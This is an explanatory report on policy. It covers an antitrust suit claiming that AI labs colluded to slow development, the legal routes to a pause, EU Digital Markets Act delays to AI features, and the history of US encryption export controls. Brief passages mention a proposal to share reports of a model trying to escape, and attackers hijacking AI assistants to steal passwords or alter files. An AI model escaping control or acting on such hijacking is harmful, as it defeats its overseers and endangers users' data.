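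The case looks weakest on whether there was an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest one, because rivals who merely watch and copy each other do not break section 1. The statement "Dario is right" hardly commits SpaceXAI to anything, and letting evaluators into a laboratory does not in itself slow its work. The weeks of private talks would help the plaintiffs more if evidence emerged that the three companies discussed pace as well as safety. Damages also look hard to prove, since the class period began only six days before the suit. Plaintiffs seeking an injunction have less to prove, because they can ask a court to prevent harm that has not yet happened.

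The case is *Buist et al. v. Anthropic PBC et al.*, number 3:26-cv-10693. No court had ruled on the allegations by 21 September, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026). Defendants in such suits usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the case, and the main question would then be whether the public statements amount to an agreement.

### How companies could pause, and how each method fares

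The lawsuit concerns an alleged deal with no written terms. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a much more definite scheme in 2023. Under it, developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, and any developer whose model failed would stop work on it. The others would be told and would stop work on similar models. Researchers would then study the danger, and work would resume once the models met agreed safety thresholds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how American competition law would treat different ways of setting this up.

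If each company decides for itself whether to pause, even under heavy public pressure, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. But a company that pauses alone may do little good, because it loses its lead while its rivals carry on.

A contract among the companies solves that problem but creates the largest legal risk. They would be agreeing to limit research and the supply of new products, and courts normally treat agreements to restrict output as illegal per se. A judge might still apply the rule of reason, for example because courts have little experience with such an arrangement. The companies could then defend the agreement, but if the engineers' case governs, only by its effects on competition. They might argue that buyers will not trust AI systems at all without common tests, but they could not argue that competing is too risky.

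The companies have a better argument if each signs a separate contract with the same outside evaluator, which tests all their models and tells them when to stop. There is then no contract between rivals, and a neutral body with fixed criteria makes the decisions. But one company's failed test still halts the others. If company A's model can design a virus, the evaluator orders company B to stop work on its own similar model, and B has promised in advance to obey. Felstead thinks the companies could make a respectable case for the rule of reason, but he also expects that a court might see the contracts as one coordinated restraint.

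A pause required by statute or regulation does not violate competition law, because the companies are obeying an order. Informal encouragement from officials does not protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

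In a later article, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) identified a problem with all the private versions. A pause works only if the companies commit to it, report their test results, check on each other and punish cheating. A plaintiff would use those same features to prove that an agreement existed. A vague understanding is safer in court but less likely to slow anything down.

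Felstead also suggests that judges might be more lenient with AI than with engineering, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. The second reason barely distinguishes the two, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer. The scale of the harm is a real difference, but the Supreme Court left judges no obvious way to take it into account.

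### The arguments over a waiver

The best argument for a waiver is that safety can be a collective action problem. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none will go first because it expects to lose customers to the others. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Competition law did not cause this failure, but it stops companies from making an agreement they could enforce against each other, which is the obvious remedy.

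Supporters also say that legal uncertainty does harm by itself, because the threat of a suit can deter companies from joint safety work. Most of this work, such as testing each other's models or sharing accident reports, would probably survive a legal challenge. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without a waiver.

Antitrust officials from both parties were not persuaded. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their replies. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from newcomers. Lina Khan, his predecessor under President Biden, thought existing laws could handle dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that companies need no exemption because the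 law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Kanter's answer is a good one for testing and information sharing, but it does not address the limits on the pace of development in Amodei's plan.

Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worried that a waiver would strengthen the biggest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Its unclear scope was one reason for suspicion. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver, but Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

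In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of competition lawyers and scholars. Most opposed an exemption and welcomed official guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought that even the rule of reason offered less than its supporters hoped, because the engineers' case arguably forbids officials to weigh lost competition against safety. That panellist preferred guidance to a statute, since officials can withdraw guidance when it goes out of date. The Chamber is a business lobby and published the replies without names, so they are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

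The car cases support the sceptics up to a point. The American carmakers had also presented their joint work as a public service, and a loosely written exemption for cooperation on safety might have protected them. A carefully written exemption could avoid this by requiring companies to publish what they agreed and let officials check the reasons, and by ending after a fixed time. Felstead proposes a similar exemption. Requiring outside evaluators would also help, because the carmakers' alleged scheme depended on outsiders not knowing what their engineers could do.

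Congress has shown more interest in exempting information sharing. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By mid-September lawmakers had reportedly added the proposal to the annual defence bill. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges about computer attacks, is a precedent. Under the proposal, company A could warn company B that A's model had tried to escape, but the two could not use the exemption to agree to delay their next releases.

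### The routes that already exist

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before it starts a joint project. The department may answer that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that AI companies have not asked because a refusal to say would leave them worse off than not asking. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, said in 2026 that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". But a favourable letter states only the department's present intention and does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

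General guidance has the same weakness. The FTC and the Justice Department published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. By July 2026 they were working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The 2000 guidelines offered "safety zones" to partners with no more than 20% of a market, or to research projects with at least three independent rivals. If the leading AI companies had all joined the same agreement, they would have struggled to qualify for either.

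The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives stronger protection because it binds the courts. It requires judges to assess a joint research venture under the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses. The partners can also recover their legal fees if they win. Joint work on tests for dangerous abilities would probably qualify. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of products, so it probably does not protect an agreement to hold a product back. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open to review.

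The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to an existing waiver. Under section 708 the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies to help provide for the national defence, which gives them a defence against government and private antitrust suits over what they do to carry it out. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in August 2020 so that suppliers could coordinate the manufacture and distribution of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. That agreement was meant to increase supply, whereas a pause would restrict it, so the government would have to explain why slower AI development serves national defence. Felstead mentions the section only as a subject for further study.

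Section 708 also depends on the President's willingness to use it. In September 2026 President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The White House still reached an accord with the companies on voluntary safety measures later that month.

By November Amodei had turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and described steps Anthropic was taking alone in the meantime. Both approaches avoid the problem in the lawsuit, since neither needs an agreement among rivals.

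## The EU's Digital Markets Act and AI features withheld from Europe

Unlike the rules on agreements between rivals, the European Union's Digital Markets Act binds large technology companies individually, without requiring proof of wrongdoing. The Act does not order companies to hold products back, but since the EU adopted it in 2022, Apple, Google and Meta have all launched products late in Europe, and Apple has explicitly blamed the Act.

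### How the Act works

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need in order to reach customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has either annual EU sales of at least €7.5 billion for three years or a market value of at least €75 billion, and also runs a service, such as an operating system, search engine or messaging app, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The European Commission then designates the company and lists the services covered, and the company has six months to comply. The Commission named the first six gatekeepers in September 2023, including Apple, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, and their duties took effect in March 2024.

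Article 6(7), the duty that matters most for AI, requires a gatekeeper to give other companies access, free of charge, to the same device features that its own products use. If Apple's assistant can read an iPhone's screen and send messages, other companies' assistants must be able to do so too. Apple can take steps to protect the phone's integrity, but only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate.

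Gatekeepers have few ways to avoid these duties. The Commission can suspend a duty that threatens the viability of the gatekeeper's business in the EU, or grant an exemption for public health or public security. The risk of thieves stealing individual users' passwords would probably not meet either test. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Markets Act*. Apple's sales were about $416 billion in its 2025 financial year, so its maximum fine for a first breach would be about $42 billion. The first fines, in April 2025, were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, for breaching other parts of the Act.

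The access duty can delay a launch because it applies as soon as the gatekeeper releases its own product. Apple might finish a feature for its own headphones in September but need until December to make it work with other brands. It could release the feature in Europe in September and risk a fine, or make European customers wait until December.

### What reached Europe late

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Gap in months | Main law involved |
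|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads (Meta) | July 2023 | December 2023 | 5 | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, text only | 18 | Data protection |
| AI Overviews (Google) | May 2024 | Early 2025 | About 9 | Unclear |
| iPhone Mirroring (Apple) | September 2024 | Still missing in September 2025 | At least 12 | Digital Markets Act |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 | Digital Markets Act |
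| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | Not released | None to measure | Probably data protection |
| Live translation on AirPods (Apple) | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 | Digital Markets Act |
| Siri AI on iPhones (Apple) | September 2026 | Still missing in November 2026 | At least 2 | Digital Markets Act |

Threads, Meta's social network for short text posts, is not an AI product, but it was the first prominent case of a delayed EU launch linked to the Act. Users sign in through Instagram, which Meta also owns, and the Act forbids gatekeepers to combine personal data from two of their services without the user's consent. Meta held Threads back from the EU in July 2023, before the Commission had named any gatekeepers. It launched Threads there three months before its duties under the Act took effect, with an option to read posts without a profile. If the Act caused the delay, it did so before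 Meta had to comply with it.

In June 2024 Apple said that it would withhold three features from the EU because of "regulatory uncertainties" under the Digital Markets Act. CoinGeek lists them as iPhone Mirroring, which lets a Mac show and control the owner's phone, improved screen sharing, and Apple Intelligence, a set of AI tools that can summarise and rewrite text. Apple Intelligence came to EU iPhones five months late, but iPhone Mirroring did not. *Apple warns of delays in the release of new features* reports that Apple said in September 2025 that it had found no secure way to adapt Mirroring for other companies' products. Apple gave the same reason for holding back some map features and live translation, in which earphones speak a translation of what someone nearby is saying. Fortune reported that Apple asked the EU to repeal the Act that month and that the Commission refused.

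These cases are roughly typical. Markeviciute (2025) writes in *Consumer waiting game* that the wait for major technology products is usually three to five months and sometimes nearly a year.

The table probably overstates the Act's effect on European users. Apple Intelligence launched in October 2024 in American English only, and the update that brought it to EU iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish. The Act therefore caused little or no delay for a German who wanted to use it in German, but a five-month delay for one who was happy to use English.

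### Delays from data protection law

To explain why they withheld AI features from Europe, Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, OpenAI cited the EU's AI Act, and Meta cited the General Data Protection Regulation, which governs the use of personal data, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). Meta postponed its assistant in 2024 after the Irish data protection regulator objected to its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts. When the assistant arrived, it handled only text, according to the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, which also reports that Meta did not release its Llama 4 model in Europe.

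The best measurement of such delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7% reached the UK late or not at all, making 68 cases across the two markets. The paper attributes 56 of these mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. It relies on public sources, so the companies' own explanations may have influenced the count.

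Data protection law was the main legal barrier, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that any other law, including the AI Act, had delayed a model, although most of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models were too new to test. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The EU and UK have similar data protection laws, so the text of the law cannot explain the difference. GovAI attributes it to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance in the EU.

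Only one delay involved the top-ranked model at the time. The web app for Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late in 2024, though developers there could build on the model from the first day. The Digital Markets Act cannot have caused the delay, because the model's maker, Anthropic, is not a gatekeeper under the Act. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market.

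The Digital Markets Act seems to matter most for features that Apple builds into its devices, which GovAI's figures leave out. A model that people use through a website needs no special access to their phones, so Article 6(7) hardly affects it. The Act becomes an obstacle when a gatekeeper connects a model to its own operating system.

### Opening Android and WhatsApp to rival assistants

The same duty is meant to bring more AI products to users. About 60% of mobile users in Europe use Google's Android system, where Google's assistant, Gemini, can do things that other assistants cannot. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must share, and on 16 July it issued a binding decision. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features. Other assistants must be able to wake when the user says a chosen word, read what is on the screen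 with the user's consent, and carry out tasks in other apps, such as ordering food. Google must provide all this for free.

Google must make most of the changes in the next major version of Android, no later than 1 August 2027. It has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time. A second decision requires Google to start sharing data from its search engine with eligible rivals, including AI chatbots that offer search, in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

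Google warned that giving outside apps such deep access could cause a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The Commission accepted part of this argument. For five of the most sensitive features, including control of other apps, Google may admit only assistants that meet security and privacy standards, and independent bodies will help certify them. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) describes this as a marked shift from the April draft, one that gives Google back some of the discretion the Commission had meant to remove.

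The decision could also cause new delays. Google must offer rivals any addition to the 11 features as soon as its own services get it. If Gemini gains a new way to control apps and the version for outsiders is not ready, Google will face the same choice Apple has faced.

The Commission's action on WhatsApp is based on the EU's ordinary law against abuse of a dominant position. In October 2025 Meta banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the WhatsApp Business API, which companies use to connect their software to the messaging service, but kept its own assistant on WhatsApp. In March 2026, after the Commission intervened, Meta let rivals return for a fee, which the Commission considered high enough to keep them out. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier terms while the investigation continued.

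Such interim orders are rare because the Commission has to show a likely breach and a risk of serious and irreparable harm before it has finished its case. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that the Commission's case was easier to make because Meta had withdrawn access it once gave. When a company refuses access from the start, the Commission generally has to show that rivals cannot do without it. Meta had five working days to comply, and the order can last until June 2029, according to Telegraph India's *European Union orders Meta to open WhatsApp to OpenAI*. Meta said it would appeal, complaining that the order gave OpenAI and other large companies a paid product for free.

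Both proceedings took about six months to produce an order. Rival assistants were due back on WhatsApp within days but have to wait about a year on Android, probably because Meta only had to restore an existing arrangement, while Google has to build new connections.

### Who kept Siri AI out of Europe?

On 8 June 2026 Apple presented Siri AI, a new version of its assistant that can search a user's messages and photos and act across apps. Apple announced the same day that EU users would not get Siri AI on iPhones or iPads. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that the Act would force the company to give any rival assistant nearly unlimited access to a user's phone. Attackers can hijack AI systems and make them steal passwords or alter files, so Apple proposed a "Trusted System Agent", software that would stand between outside assistants and the phone. Apple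 offered to launch Siri AI in the EU and phase in this software over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products in the EU", Newsday reported. He said the decision was Apple's alone. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, he said Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU standards and had instead asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. Apple and the Commission are probably describing the same proposal. A call on 30 June between Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology commissioner did not settle the dispute.

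The best evidence that the Act mattered is that Apple released Siri AI on Macs in the EU in September. The Commission has listed the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under the Act but not the Mac's. Data protection law and the AI Act apply to all three, so neither explains why Apple treated them differently. Language doesn't explain it either. Many Europeans would have had little use for Siri AI anyway, though, because in October it worked fully only in American English, according to Heute's *Apple-KI*.

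Regnier was right about the law, but he left out the consequences for Apple of launching without a solution the Commission accepted. The security problem is real. The Commission allowed Google to restrict the riskiest features to certified assistants and gave it a year or more to make the changes while Gemini remained available. Apple asked for 18 months on similar terms, and the Commission did not agree. The legal positions differ, since the Android decision sets out how to meet a duty that has applied since 2024 and does not suspend that duty. But EU users would see little difference between the two arrangements, apart from having Siri AI.

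Apple may also have gained from the delay. Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman suspects that the company is using the missing feature to turn frustrated customers against the Commission, according to appgefahren's *Siri AI lässt Europa weiter warten*. CEPA reports that many European policymakers had similar suspicions about earlier delays. No public evidence settles the question, and a company that feared a fine would have behaved in much the same way.

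Apple chose to delay Siri AI in Europe, though it could have opened the phone to rivals on the Commission's terms or launched and fought a fine in court. Infobae's *Apple aplazaría varios meses la llegada de Siri AI* (2026) reports that Gurman's best case is a delay of about five months, as with Apple Intelligence. Apple still had no date in early November, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*. Most of the completed delays that companies blamed on the Act lasted three to five months, but iPhone Mirroring has been withheld for more than a year because Apple found no design it was willing to share. Meanwhile, Europeans could use ChatGPT or Claude as ordinary apps on the same phones, but they had no assistant that could work inside their other apps.

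## US controls on encryption, 1976–2000

From the 1970s to 2000, the US government used export licences and secrecy orders on patents to slow the spread of strong encryption. A company that breaks export rules risks criminal charges, not just a fine like the one Apple risked in Europe.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s most of the expertise belonged to governments, and in the United States to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. Their idea, public-key cryptography, now protects most of the web. The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break and notice how weak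 their existing ones were.

### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) about a symposium where Hellman's group and others were due to present papers on encryption. He warned that the speakers and the IEEE could be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982). The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would support them. The government took no action, and a Senate committee later found that Meyer had written on his own initiative. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) also treats the warning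 as unofficial.

The patent system gave the NSA power to keep inventions secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must keep an application secret if the head of a defence agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), nobody could overrule that opinion, and no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. Inventors had a right to compensation, but they had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders.

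George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him not to reveal the invention to anyone except federal agents, under threat of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason and no end date.

Carl Nicolai and his partners applied for a patent in the same month. Their Phasorphone scrambled speech on citizens' band and marine radio, and they could adapt it for telephones, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. It cost about $100, far less than similar devices. Time reported that the inventors had turned down research contracts and consulting work from the NSA. They received their secrecy order in April 1978.

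The NSA was divided over the scrambler, according to the agency's declassified history, which a reader quotes in a comment on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). Neither the research directorate nor the one that protects American communications thought the invention should be secret. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, said so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate disagreed, and the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, decided to "err on the side of national security".

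The inventors protested, and newspapers took up both cases. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978, after about two months, and the scrambler's in October, after about six. The law gave inventors almost no way to challenge an order. Publicity got these two orders lifted, but few other inventors had that help. Between 4,100 and 5,100 secrecy orders were in force at any time from 1959 to the late 1970s, and the blog's reader cites 5,915 for 2020.

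### Review before publication

After these retreats the NSA tried negotiation. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a nine-member study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered requiring authors to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA before publication. It rejected the idea, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the agency needed.

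The group recommended a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency could ask for changes, cuts or a delay, giving its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors could ignore the outcome. Davida, who sat on the group, wrote a dissent arguing that a voluntary system might become compulsory.

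By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the system. The NSA saw a security problem in only two and settled both with the authors, so the review held back almost nothing. Wallerstein thought cryptography suited this arrangement unusually well, because a few dozen researchers wrote fewer than 100 papers a year and the NSA had the expertise to read them. But the NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, since it received each manuscript at the same time as the journal.

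Research grants gave officials another way to restrain cryptography. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of American basic research, had agreed in 1977 to show the NSA the cryptography proposals it received. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA public-key system, and suggested that they ask the NSA about funding instead. The foundation funded both projects anyway. Adleman's grant required him to withhold any result that might need classification while officials reviewed it for up to 60 days. Rivest's university, MIT, negotiated different wording.

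### Export licences and the 40-bit limit

Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but most encryption products were on the State Department's Munitions List alongside weapons, and the NSA advised on licences to sell them abroad. Under a 1992 compromise between the government and the software industry, companies could export mass-market programs after a quick review if the programs used approved ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits.

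A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, uses a 56-bit key, which has about 72 quadrillion possible values, or 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many. A group of computers that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key and about 35 billion trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

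On average, a key search succeeds after trying about half the possible keys, and with luck much sooner. In the 1990s, researchers and volunteers publicly ran several such searches to show how little protection the short keys gave.

| Date | Key length | Who found the key | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez, a French researcher | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley | 3.5 hours |
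| June 1997 | 56 bits | Volunteers on the internet | About 96 days |
| February 1998 | 56 bits | Volunteers on the internet | About 40 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | The Electronic Frontier Foundation | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | The foundation and volunteers together | 22 hours |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built its machine for less than $250,000. The machine could test roughly 90 billion keys a second, enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Intelligence agencies had far more money and had presumably been able to break 40-bit keys this way for years, which was why the limit suited them.

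The rules forced American companies either to make two versions of a product or to sell one weak version to everyone. Netscape, then the leading web browser, had a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. Many Americans used the weak version too, because it was easier to get. Lotus took a different approach in 1996 with its Notes email program. The international edition used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 of the bits, so the agency had to search only 40 bits while anyone else had to search all 64. In 1997 a newspaper story about the arrangement caused an outcry in Sweden, where politicians and officials used the program.

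### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to allow much stronger encryption on condition that the government could decode the messages. Its Clipper chip, mainly for telephones, used an 80-bit key and a cipher the NSA had designed and kept secret. Each chip had its own built-in key. The government would split a copy of that key into two parts, each useless alone, and give one to each of two federal agencies, an arrangement known as key escrow. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both parts and decode the calls.

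Clipper was voluntary, but the administration hoped that government orders would make it cheap and common, and it offered easier export as an incentive. Foreign customers, however, had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held. The government asked for public comments and received about 300, nearly all hostile. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the escrow. AT&T had built Clipper into a telephone device, but few people outside the government wanted one.

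In 1995 officials kept the principle but changed the details, offering to allow the export of software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved body held copies of the keys. Companies showed little interest in this offer either.

### Why the controls eroded

Anyone could already read the design of DES in a government standard and the RSA system in a scientific journal. Secrecy had also not stopped other people from making the same discoveries. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s. Americans found it independently within a few years, although GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997.

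In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people soon put it on the internet, and copies spread abroad. Later versions used a 128-bit cipher designed in Switzerland. The US Customs Service began investigating in 1993 whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, by which time people around the world were using the program.

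The investigation also showed how awkward the rules had become, because they did not cover printed books. MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book in 1995. Two years later volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software. The State Department let Phil Karn, an engineer, export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the same code, and a federal judge upheld the refusal in 1996.

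Foreign companies sold strong encryption that US controls restricted American companies from exporting. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in June 1999, and at least 167 of them used strong ciphers. The count is better evidence of foreign supply than of lost American sales, because it does not measure how good the products were or how many people bought them. Free foreign tools probably mattered more. Eric Young, an Australian, wrote a free library of encryption code that programmers around the world built into web servers. Fortify, a free program written outside the United States, upgraded export copies of Netscape to 128-bit encryption. In January 1999 RSA Data Security, an American company, opened an Australian subsidiary to sell strong encryption and hired Young to work there.

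The Clinton administration tried to persuade other governments to restrict encryption exports too. In December 1998 the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to control exports of mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits. But each member decides for itself which licences to grant, and the agreement did not cover free public software.

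American software companies lobbied hard against the controls because they wanted foreign customers. The growth of online shopping helped their case, since weak keys put credit card numbers at risk as well as diplomatic secrets. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to end most of the controls. The FBI and the NSA opposed the bill, and it never became law, but the administration could see that Congress might act if the administration did not.

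Court rulings added to the pressure on the controls. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish his encryption program and a paper about it. Officials told him that he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995 with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's help. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech, because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. That December she ruled that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment.

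The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her in May 1999 by two votes to one. The majority objected that the licensing system let an official stop a scientist from publishing without a clear standard, a firm deadline or proper review by a court. It did not hold that the government could never control encryption. Courts have long been suspicious of such "prior restraints" on speech, so many of the features that make export licensing of goods quick and hard to challenge made it legally vulnerable when applied to speech.

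The victory left no binding precedent. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and neighbouring states, also ruled that source code is protected speech, but it left open whether the export rules were valid. Lawyers now argue over whether the same reasoning applies to the trained parameters of AI models.

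### The relaxation, 1996–2000

The government relaxed the controls in steps. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. For the next two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", largely a new name for escrow, and Commerce checked their progress every six months. In 1997 the department also let Netscape and Microsoft export 128-bit encryption for online banking.

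At the end of 1998 the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. It also allowed keys of any length for the foreign branches of American companies, and for banks, insurers, health providers and online merchants in more than 40 countries. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine had found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, so the new general limit was no longer safe.

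The rules of 14 January 2000 ended most of the restrictions. After a single technical review, companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers everywhere except a few countries under sanctions. Programmers could post free source code online as long as they notified the government. In October 2000 Commerce let companies sell to governments in the European Union and eight other countries on similar terms. That month the US standards agency chose a cipher by two Belgians to replace DES.

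The Bernstein case probably sped up the last step in relaxing the controls, and the new rules' treatment of source code addressed Bernstein's main complaint. But the relaxation had begun in 1996, before any appeals court had ruled, and the White House had several reasons to continue. The limits were harming American companies, and determined foreigners could already get strong encryption for free.

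### What the controls achieved

The rules affected people who used whatever encryption came with their software. American buyers could get a 128-bit browser from 1995, but most foreign customers had to wait until 2000, about five years longer, unless they found a tool such as Fortify. The rules never kept strong encryption from a careful user, and a hostile government could have written its own.

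Part of that delay might have happened anyway. RSA's American patent ran until September 2000, so many companies had to pay to use the most popular public-key system whatever the export rules allowed. Demand was also weak. Email encryption stayed rare after 2000, when export law no longer restricted it, because most people found it too much trouble. The export controls probably had the largest effect where encryption required nothing of users, as in web browsers. The NSA's gains from five more years of weakly encrypted foreign traffic are secret, so nobody outside government can compare them with the harm the controls did.

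The export limits were aimed at foreigners, but they still weakened security for Americans and foreigners alike 15 years after the government relaxed them. Web servers and browsers built in the 1990s had to support the export ciphers, and programmers left that support in place for years after the law stopped requiring it. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, and in May another called Logjam. Both let attackers force modern connections to use 512-bit keys, the export limit for public-key systems, which need far longer keys than ordinary ciphers for the same strength. When FREAK was announced, about a third of web servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the one for the NSA's public website. Logjam affected about 8% of the million most popular sites.

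### The NSA's request to AI companies in December 2026

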